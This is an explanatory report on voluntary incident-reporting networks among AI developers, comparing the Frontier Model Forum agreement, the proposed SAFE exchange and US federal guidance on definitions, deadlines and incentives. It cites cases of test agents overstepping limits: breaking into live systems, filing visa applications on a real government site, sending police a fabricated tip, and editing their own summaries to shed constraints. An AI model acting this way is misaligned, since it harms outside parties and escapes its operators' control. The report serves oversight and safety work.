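# Voluntary incident reporting networks for AI developers and how they hold up in emergencies

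## What a voluntary reporting network is, and which ones AI developers have

In a voluntary incident reporting network, organisations tell each other, or a shared body, about failures and near misses although no law requires them to. Airlines, nuclear plant operators and computer security teams have run such networks for decades. The leading AI companies signed their first agreement in March 2025, and as of November 2026 most other arrangements among AI developers were either drafts or a few weeks old.

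A mistake from 2026 shows why a developer would want to hear about a competitor's failures. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran security tests in which it told its models that they were in an offline simulation. Because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other, the test machines were on the live internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. (TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, outlines the incident.) Any developer that tests models through an outside firm can make the same mistake. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test machine would catch it and probably takes minutes, but a developer may not think to do this until somebody reports the same mistake elsewhere.

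Anthropic's mistake led to an *incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a boundary people have set for it. If an engineer had spotted the open connection before the tests began, it would have been a *near miss*, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. In a *control incident*, which is narrower, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools rather than only producing text) breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) It is arguable whether Anthropic's tests produced a control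 incident if the models were following the test's instructions and the fault lay in what they could reach.

A *member* is an organisation that has agreed to report to the network. The *hub* is the body that receives members' reports, analyses them and sends out warnings.

Members share two kinds of information, and much of the difficulty with these networks comes from treating them as one. *Threat information* is about outside attackers and their methods, such as a new trick criminals use to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A company can share this without admitting anything. An *own-failure report* is a member's account of something that went wrong in its own systems or conduct, such as test machines being online without its knowledge.

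Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions of an AI incident fall into two groups. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm, and the EU's AI Act does roughly the same for its "serious incidents". Other definitions include events that could have caused harm. Under the OECD's wording, an open connection that an engineer closes before anyone breaks in would not be an incident. That seems the wrong choice for a network meant for learning, since the near miss and the break-in have the same cause and the same fix. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

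### Sharing, reporting and responding

The main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, uses the word "reporting" in a narrow sense. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023 ("frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day). In a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Forum argues that people confuse these three activities and build bad institutions as a result. A condensed version of its comparison follows.

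| | When | Direction | Purpose | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | All the time | Many-way | Learning and prevention | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | After an event, within a set period | One way, usually company to authority | Oversight | Regulators and oversight bodies |
| Incident response | As soon as somebody identifies an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair | Internal teams and affected parties |

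The Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean formally notifying a government body, usually because a law or an order requires it, though it can be voluntary. Information sharing depends on trust, and the Forum warns that its value falls quickly once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive edge. Incident response means stopping the damage, and a body that can receive reports does not necessarily have the staff or procedures to act on them.

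The Forum's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, so it has a self-interested reason to worry about broad mandatory duties. The distinction is still useful, particularly because it separates response from the other two. A network can be good at circulating lessons but no help during an incident.

This report uses "reporting" more broadly than the Forum does, to include voluntary reports to peers as well as to authorities. If one developer writes to another about a safeguard that failed, that counts as a report here, although the Forum would call it information sharing. This report uses the broader meaning because the Forum uses the same term for a company admitting its own failure to competitors and for a company passing on a tip about hackers.

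### Three forms of network

AI developers can report voluntarily in three kinds of place, and the most important difference between them is who gets to hear.

The Forum's agreement is the AI example of **a closed exchange among competitors**, in which a few companies with similar systems and problems tell each other things they would not tell the public. The clearest glimpse of it at work is in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that relied on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help each other detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a rival model on the outputs of theirs in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it took part; Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One of the people familiar with the matter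 said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. This is the easiest kind of threat information to share, because the adversary is an outsider and all the companies sharing it are losing money to that adversary. The case is decent evidence that fierce competitors can run a working channel, but very weak evidence that they would use it to describe their own mistakes.

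In **an open exchange under independent governance**, anyone with a stake can join and a neutral body acts as the hub. The AI example, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still only a proposal. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, released it for comment in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a confidential channel for security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses. The draft calls on cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part alongside AI developers, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). It is unclear how independent SAFE would be, because Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

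The October guidance asks developers to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with units at NIST and the National Security Agency (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). For ordinary cyber incidents, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, already runs a reporting portal and encourages organisations outside the federal government to use it voluntarily. It released a more detailed form on 9 November 2026, and a CISA official said the agency uses the answers to spot emerging attack campaigns and warn likely targets (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*). NIST is also planning a looser "community of interest" in which organisations would exchange lessons from AI incidents (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

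Who would have learned of Anthropic's misconfigured tests depends on the channel used. Through a closed exchange, five other large developers would have known to check their own test machines. The organisations affected by the tests would not have been told, nor would the evaluation partner's other clients, unless they were among the five. An open exchange could have reached all of these, but it would also have told many more people. The government channel would have informed the agencies, and whether anyone else found out would have depended on what the agencies passed on.

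A reporting network made up only of developers leaves out many of those who get hurt. A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and by the same count none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security software, so it has an interest in stressing this, but the basic point holds up.

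### Public databases are something else

Several public databases record AI incidents, but they are not reporting networks, because they have no members in the sense above. Outsiders fill them, mostly from the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AIAAIC stands for AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

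Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. Anyone may submit, and reviewers check each entry before publication. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's entries. Its most common sources were newspapers and technology sites, led by The Guardian (143 reports), then The Verge and The New York Times. Agarwal and Nene found no incentive to report to either database. The closest thing to one is the AI Incident Database's leaderboard of submitters, which Sidhu and colleagues mention. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable news media and, at the time of Agarwal and Nene's study, did not take submissions from the public.

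A database built this way contains what journalists found out. If a developer discovers that its test machines are online and quietly unplugs them, there is no news report for anyone to submit. Agarwal and Nene also judged that neither database had enough fields on the cause and context of an incident for thorough analysis. The two had only six fields in common, so they are hard to combine.

The databases, however, don't depend on anyone's cooperation. In the 2024 data, Tesla (39) and Facebook (36) had the most entries as deployers of the AI system involved, and it seems unlikely that either would have volunteered many of those cases to its competitors. Press-based collection works well for harm to the public from products already on sale, but it captures the least about failures inside laboratories, so a network of developers would have to fill that gap.

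### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading AI developers have one such network, the Frontier Model Forum's. The Forum made its information-sharing agreement public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All its member firms had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Over the preceding year, the Forum had worked with the firms' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed. It also built the technical means to exchange information confidentially, taking into account trade secrets and antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

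In some early trials, the Forum made sure researchers at the other firms heard when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Because this material was already public, the trials tested the Forum's ability to pass on information more than the firms' willingness to disclose it.

Information has to fall into one of three categories before the agreement covers it:

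- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which is tampering with the material a model learns from.
- *Threats* of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, including who might be behind an attack and how they go about it.
- *Capabilities of concern*, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale. Here the examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

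None of the three categories is for members' own incidents, though some of what happens in an incident would fit on a generous reading. For example, Anthropic could have reported its models' skill at breaking into networks as a capability of concern. But other developers most needed to know that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test machines online. That is a flaw in a company's procedures, and all three categories are about models and the people who attack them. The published terms don't prevent members from volunteering such information informally, but they don't call for it either.

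The Forum argues in its May 2026 brief that near misses and other early signs mostly fall below the threshold for formal reports to government, and that voluntary channels are generally the better place to raise and analyse them. That seems right, but the Forum's own voluntary channel does not list near misses among the things to share. The Linux Foundation made a related complaint when it launched SAFE, though it was promoting an alternative. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes the foundation as finding no broadly adopted community framework for sharing AI operational failures in confidence.

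The Forum says the narrow scope is deliberate, arguing that well-defined categories bring together the teams who work on a problem and keep the material useful to them, so they keep taking part. The agreement also permits recipients to use the information in only nine ways, all for safety and security purposes: detecting threats, making model development safer, preparing incident response plans, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse or anomalous behaviour, and looking for weaknesses in their own systems. A firm that learns of a competitor's dangerous capability may therefore test its own models for it, but may not use the information to build a product. The incident response use covers working out procedures in advance, and none of the nine covers coordinating a live emergency.

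The only evidence of results comes from the Forum's own statements. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had successfully shared information of the covered kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their work on making models safer. The May brief called the first year promising and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives a count of reports, a breakdown by category or firm, or an example of a warning that led to a fix. Confidentiality explains the missing examples better than the missing totals, which would reveal very little about anyone. The products that are easiest to check are guidance documents and evaluation datasets on "dual-use" prompts, which are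 questions in biology or computer security that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In February the Forum was still promising more detail on those products later in the year. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the channel exists and that members use it, but cannot tell from the Forum's publications how much they use it or whether it has prevented anything.

The Forum wants the network to grow. In its February update, it announced a plan to pilot sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and in its May brief it added that it was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. The six participating firms do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. To become a full member, a firm must meet the criteria in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, which include showing that it can develop or deploy frontier models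 at scale. Growth has been slow. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the brief still listed the same six participating firms two years later. The scope had not changed by late June 2026 either, when Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* listed the three original categories.

Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine and expel its members. If the new authority acquired similar powers, a developer would have more reason to hesitate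 before reporting a failure to it than to the Forum.

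## Deciding what members report, to whom and how fast

Before anyone can report anything, a network's founders have to settle which events count, who hears about them and how soon. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and broke the design of a system into seven choices:

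- the goal, which can be learning from failures or holding someone accountable for them
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident (safety, rights or security)
- how far a risk must have developed before it counts
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

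A reporting system's goal constrains what members report, to whom and how fast. One system could in theory serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that few do. Companies will be reluctant to volunteer their failures to a body they expect to fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems where a government wants both. A voluntary network is nearly always for learning, so a member should report whatever would help another member avoid the same failure, even if nobody is to blame and nobody got hurt.

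### The texts a network can borrow from

Of the texts that appeared between August and October 2026, only the SAFE draft describes a network. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* went out as a request for comments on 4 August, one week after SAFE's parent body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had formed, and presents the draft as the start of a community discussion. SiliconANGLE reported that day that the alliance already had more than 120 member organisations and that Amazon and Microsoft were contributing code to it, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. This is a serious gap, because the alliance was writing rules for reporting incidents like those OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in the previous two weeks, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Belonging to the alliance doesn't commit a company to SAFE, which nobody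 could join while it was a draft.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published final guidance on 16 October, but only three of its ten practices deal with reporting. The others cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding and recovering. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It is voluntary, but the lawyers who summarised it for National Law Review expect it to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably.

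OpenAI also published rules for itself, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, along with six reports of worrying model behaviour. Eleven days earlier, the company had acknowledged that it never publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The framework is one company's promise to the public, so it has no members and no hub. OpenAI hopes others will adopt something similar, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes it as saying that no industry-wide framework with explicit standards existed. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

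### Which events count

SAFE would cover security incidents, agent misbehaviour and some near misses. Its most distinctive rule, in the draft quoted by Axios, is that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member that thought its agent was in a simulation can offer that as an explanation but still has to report the event. The drafters presumably had in mind Anthropic's misconfigured tests, which the company had disclosed four days before the draft appeared.

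This is a good rule for a network meant for learning. When an agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the engineers' good intentions don't reduce the harm, and an honest mistake is more likely than a deliberate act to recur at a competitor. The rule also clarifies that "voluntary" under SAFE would mean an organisation chooses whether to join but has duties once it does.

Under the federal definition, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and that compromise policies (even implicit ones), controls or security measures that limit the task or keep humans in charge. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. Unlike the usual cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its data,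 a control incident originates in the AI system.

The agencies' examples listed in National Law Review go well beyond hacking. They include operating physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties, making unauthorised financial transactions and exploiting a weakness introduced by human error. The last example is relevant to Anthropic's misconfigured tests, since a developer can't deny that a control incident took place merely because its own staff left the machines online.

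An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore treat actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, or from a backdoored model, which somebody has secretly altered to misbehave when triggered.

There is a sensible case for this exclusion. When someone has attacked an agent, investigators need information about the attacker, and cybersecurity channels already exist to collect it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain, similarly distinguishes security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. MeriTalk reports that NIST may divide its main incident response guide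 along roughly the same line, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A hub that mixes the two kinds of incident will struggle to see how often agents depart from their instructions without anyone prompting them to.

The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for organisations that may end up as victims. The exclusion is also hard to apply in practice, because an engineer who finds that an agent has sent files to a strange address often can't tell on the first day whether a hidden instruction caused it. If members have to establish the cause before they know which channel to use, reports will arrive late. It would be better to take both kinds of incident on one form and let the hub sort them once the cause is known.

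### The visa applications

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, described by Hoefer, shows how far the definitions diverge. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy did not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's live website and submitted it. It sent 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the episode had never compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

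The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and the visa applications fit none of them well. No outsider attacked the model. Anthropic could argue that a model that strays from a practice page to a live website has a weakness in its intended functioning. It could also argue that the model showed a worrying degree of autonomy, but filling in web forms is hardly a capability that could cause large-scale harm.

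Under SAFE, the applications would most likely be reportable as agent misbehaviour. The rule on intent excludes the obvious defence, that everyone at Anthropic meant the form to be a practice copy.

Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident under the federal definition, and that seems right. Nobody told the model to use the live site, and the practice environment implied a limit on the task. The agencies also list contacting outside parties without authorisation as an example. The main doubt is over the word "significant", since 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed did little damage. A company that preferred to keep quiet could use that word to justify not reporting.

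This was a near miss by Wei and Heim's definition and not an incident by the OECD's, which requires actual harm.

If the model had instead gone to the live site because an attacker had planted a hidden instruction on a web page, the answers would change as follows.

| | Does the actual event count? | Would it count with a hidden instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Doubtful | Yes, as an attack on a model |
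| SAFE draft | Yes, as agent misbehaviour | Yes, as a security incident |
| Federal definition | Yes, if 20 filings are "significant" | No, because an adversary directed it |
| OECD definition | No, because it caused no harm | No, because it caused no harm |

The Forum's categories cover most of what the federal definition leaves out, and vice versa. A developer that used both channels could report most events, but each kind would go to a different audience, and neither audience would see them all. SAFE's breadth is an advantage here, because it is the only one of the four that covers both kinds.

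### Near misses and the price of breadth

Wei and Heim distinguish four stages of risk. A hazard is a faulty condition in a system, and it becomes a situation when the system comes into contact with the outside world. The third stage is a near miss, and the fourth is a harm event, in which the harm happens. On a strict reading, if an engineer finds that test machines are online before any test has run, that is a hazard or a situation, because no event has taken place yet. The federal wording for a near miss is looser and covers any event that stopped short of an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. Some members will still read "event" narrowly, so a network that wants reports of open connections should explicitly ask for dangerous conditions.

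Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part of SAFE, because nobody publishes anything when an agent probes a boundary and fails. He added that many agent failures have no patch to issue, so the usual system for announcing software flaws doesn't suit them. Hoefer argues that collecting many near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which is hard to see from a single accident.

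The argument against requiring a separate report for every blocked attempt is that there could be too many. The federal agencies advise operators to build their controls on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as National Law Review quotes them. If attempts are that common, reporting each one would overwhelm the hub and take up a lot of engineers' time. One of OpenAI's six reports concerns an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to carry on its own work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Other developers would have learned little more from 27 separate reports than they did from the one. SAFE covers only certain near misses, apparently for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar concern, and defends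 its narrow categories on the grounds that they keep the material useful to the specialists who read it.

The problems caused by narrow definitions are harder to notice, because a network doesn't receive the reports it never asked for. The visa applications in May harmed nobody, so if members had to report only incidents that caused harm, Anthropic would have had nothing to report before the model filed more in August, even if it had noticed the first ones immediately.

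Much of this dispute depends on how much work a report takes and who has to read it. Broad reporting is a burden if each report takes a day to write and goes to every member, but much less so if a blocked attempt just adds one to a monthly count that only the hub reads. A reasonable starting rule would be to require an individual report whenever an agent's action reaches a system outside the developer or gets past a control meant to stop it. Members could report blocked attempts as periodic totals, with one worked example of each type. The exact threshold is a guess at this stage, and founders should expect to move it after the first few months of reports.

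### Who submits and who hears first

Individuals can report incidents as well as companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 per cent, which covered collisions that others had also reported. Those shares are modest, but pilots can hardly miss such a collision. Reports from others may matter more for AI incidents, because the owner of a website may notice that an agent has filed something there before the agent's developer does.

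A network of AI developers could therefore accept reports from evaluation firms, cloud providers and the organisations that agents affect, and it should make reporting easy for them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a flaw in an AI system. Recipients also want different information and use incompatible categories of harm, and reporting to one developer doesn't make it any faster to report to the next. A hub that used one form and forwarded the reports would let outsiders explain a problem only once.

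A company can let whoever notices a problem decide whether to report it, or leave that decision to management. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case and ask for public disclosure, but safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish. This catches more cases than relying on management alone would, but the company can still withhold an embarrassing one. A network could limit this by asking members how many cases their employees flagged and how many of those they reported to the network.

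Those affected by an incident have the strongest claim to hear first, because they may still be able to limit the damage by changing a password or deleting a false record. SAFE and the federal guidance both support this. SAFE's members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and would have 72 hours to tell customers about a "credible" exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The federal guidance extends notification to third parties whose systems an agent exploited on the way to its final target. Developers should also give affected parties' response teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the evaluation and infrastructure providers involved.

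The two texts then differ on who receives the reports. SAFE's members report to the hub. A developer following the federal guidance first makes any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tells the designated units at NIST and the NSA, and shares details with the public where appropriate. A government unit can involve law enforcement or draw on intelligence about foreign attackers, but a peer network is more likely to reach an engineer at another company who is about to make the same mistake.

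Developers may soon have to report to a third recipient. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process (Hoefer). If that process uses its own form and definitions, the same few people at a developer will have to describe the same event several times in its first hours. A voluntary hub can probably do little about this except copy the government's form as closely as possible.

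### What goes into a report

It helps to separate the evidence a member keeps, which should be extensive, from the report it sends. According to Axios, SAFE's members would preserve prompts, tool calls, traces of what the agent did, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. The federal agencies add the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the test environment, and a record of actions that the controls rejected. They want logs that nobody can tamper with unnoticed. They also advise having humans verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family than the one under investigation, presumably in case related models share its faults.

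Reports on agents need this much detail because agents' failures unfold over many steps. With an ordinary chatbot, one prompt and one answer may be enough to show what went wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that a report on an agent should record the whole path to the failure, including what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, how much autonomy it had and what it exchanged with other agents. Investigators can't count on recreating the event later, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 noted this problem and called for common report formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

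Sending all of this to a hub would be a mistake. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting infrastructure. A store of detailed accounts of how agents got past their controls would be valuable to attackers and to anyone suing a member. A private hub also cannot grant a safe harbour, a legal promise that a report will not be used against whoever made it.

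The first report can be short. The federal agencies advise developers to focus on what an agent did without authorization and why, not only on which systems it compromised. For a peer network, that suggests five items: what the agent was supposed to do, what it did, which control failed or was missing, whom it affected, and what other members should check. For Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the last item would be one line telling members to check the connection. Members should also report how many times the behaviour occurred, because otherwise one member could count the visa applications as one incident and another as 20.

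### Deadlines and the disclosure lag

The *disclosure lag* is the time from an event to its disclosure. It has three parts: the time the developer takes to detect the event, to notify those affected, and to tell anyone else, such as a hub or the public.

SAFE's deadlines apply to the second and third parts. Besides notifying those affected as soon as possible, a member would send the hub a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on its remedies within 90 days. This staging is the draft's best feature, because four days is too short to establish a cause but long enough to report that something happened and what to look out for. A member that had to send one complete report would have a good excuse to wait until the investigation ended.

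OpenAI sets publication deadlines only for its simpler cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which may involve notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI has said that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would have gone on this slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about therefore have no deadline. Delaying a full account can be reasonable, since early publication can expose a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, but that doesn't justify delaying a short confidential notice, as SAFE's four-day report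 would be. The federal guidance is vaguer than either scheme. Its standard for public disclosure is "as early as feasible", The Vanguard USA reports.

Detecting an incident can take longer than reporting it, and reporting deadlines do little to speed up detection. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. According to TechRadar, Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days, until about 28 September. It told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic detected it. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, while a deadline that starts when the developer notices the incident would have made almost no difference.

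Deadlines of that kind also reward members for looking less hard for incidents, because a member that finds fewer has fewer deadlines to meet. A network can partly counter this by asking for three dates in every report: when the event happened, when the member noticed it, and when it told those affected. TechRadar, for example, gives 84 days between a breach by an OpenAI agent and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government, but that figure alone doesn't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to tell the government.

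Late detection can also mean that the evidence has already been deleted. EU law requires some AI logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a gradual attack may go unrecognised for longer than that. The same could happen with an agent's own misbehaviour. OpenAI said it had observed its six cases in the previous six months, but The Indian Express dates one of them to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed that case months after it happened. Members should agree to keep their logs for at least a year, because a hub can learn very little from an incident without its records.

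## Getting organisations to join and keep reporting

A developer that reports its own failure bears most of the downsides, while other organisations get most of the benefits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) made this point, and Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote it in their collection of sources on AI incident reporting. By the time a developer writes a report, it has usually learned what it can from the failure, so the report mainly helps competitors avoid the same problem. In the short run, this means a member does best by reading other members' reports without sending any of its own.

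*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four worries that discourage developers from reporting. A report might reveal trade secrets, damage the developer's reputation or help somebody sue it, and its competitors might not take the same risk. All four apply to Anthropic's misconfigured tests. A confidential report would have shown competitors how well Anthropic's models could break into networks and how poorly the company had checked its test machines. The organisations the models broke into might have sought the report as evidence, and Anthropic would have had no guarantee of hearing about OpenAI's mistakes in return.

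Members risk much less by sharing threat information than by reporting their own failures. A member that reports a new jailbreak admits that one of its safeguards failed, but the same jailbreak probably works on its competitors' models too, so the member doesn't look much worse than they do. A network can therefore receive plenty of threat information and no reports of members' own failures. Founders should count the two separately, or a high total will hide the lack of failure reports.

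Most experts surveyed support incident reporting. Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 96 per cent of 51 respondents agreed that leading developers should report accidents and near misses to government bodies and to each other. In the same survey, 92 per cent of 38 respondents supported sharing threat intelligence and information about security incidents. Support was therefore at least as high for reporting accidents and near misses, which is the more burdensome of the two for developers. Yet when Stein-Perlman and colleagues wrote, they knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI developer. Agreeing that companies in general should report is easier than reporting a specific failure at your own company.

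### When a report is worth its cost

A member that expects to stay in a network for years has something to lose by keeping quiet. A simple repeated game shows when that is enough. In each period, say a year, members benefit from one another's reports. A member that has had an incident can report it and bear the cost now, or stay silent and risk exclusion from the network. It reports if

c ≤ p·δ·V

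The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of reporting, compared with staying silent | 1 |
| p | Chance that the others discover the silence and exclude the member | 0.5 |
| δ | Weight the member gives to the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
| v | Net gain from membership in each period | 0.5 |
| V | Continuation value: what the member expects to gain by staying in | v/(1−δ) = 5 |

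V is the sum of all future gains, with each counted at 0.9 times the one before, so V = 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. Exclusion would start in the next period, so the member multiplies V by 0.9, and then by 0.5 for the chance that its silence is caught. The right side is then 2.25, which is more than the cost of 1, so the member reports.

With the other values unchanged, the member would report only if the chance of discovery and exclusion were at least about 0.22. Similarly, the weight it gives the next period, δ, would have to be at least 0.8. This second condition matters for a network that might not last. If members think the network has a one-in-five chance of closing each year, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, the right side falls to about 0.64, and the member stays silent.

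In the same network, a member may share jailbreaks but withhold reports of its own serious failures, because it has more to lose by admitting them. Suppose it loses 0.05 by passing on a jailbreak and 3 by admitting a serious failure. It would share the jailbreak even if staying silent carried only about a 1 per cent chance of exclusion, but it would report the failure only if that chance were at least two in three.

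Getting organisations to join is also much easier than getting them to report. Joining is worthwhile whenever v is positive, and a member that never reports can still benefit. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of whether a network works.

The formula depends on a threat of exclusion that a real network might struggle to carry out. If the Frontier Model Forum excluded OpenAI from its exchange, the other five firms would lose whatever OpenAI had been sharing, and OpenAI knows this. If a network discovers half of all unreported incidents but excludes only two in five of the members it catches, p is 0.2 and the right side is 0.9, just too little to make the member report. A milder penalty, such as losing access to detailed analyses for six months, would be more credible but would also deter less.

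Excluding a member also has little effect if outsiders can read everything. Under the SAFE draft, members would publish preliminary accounts of incidents within 30 days where appropriate. This would benefit the public, but an excluded member would lose mainly a few weeks' head start and any details that were never made public. A network has to choose how much of its value to reserve for those who contribute.

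### What economists found about sharing security information

Economists began studying this problem when the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), networks through which companies tell each other about computer security threats and breaches. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. If one firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other.

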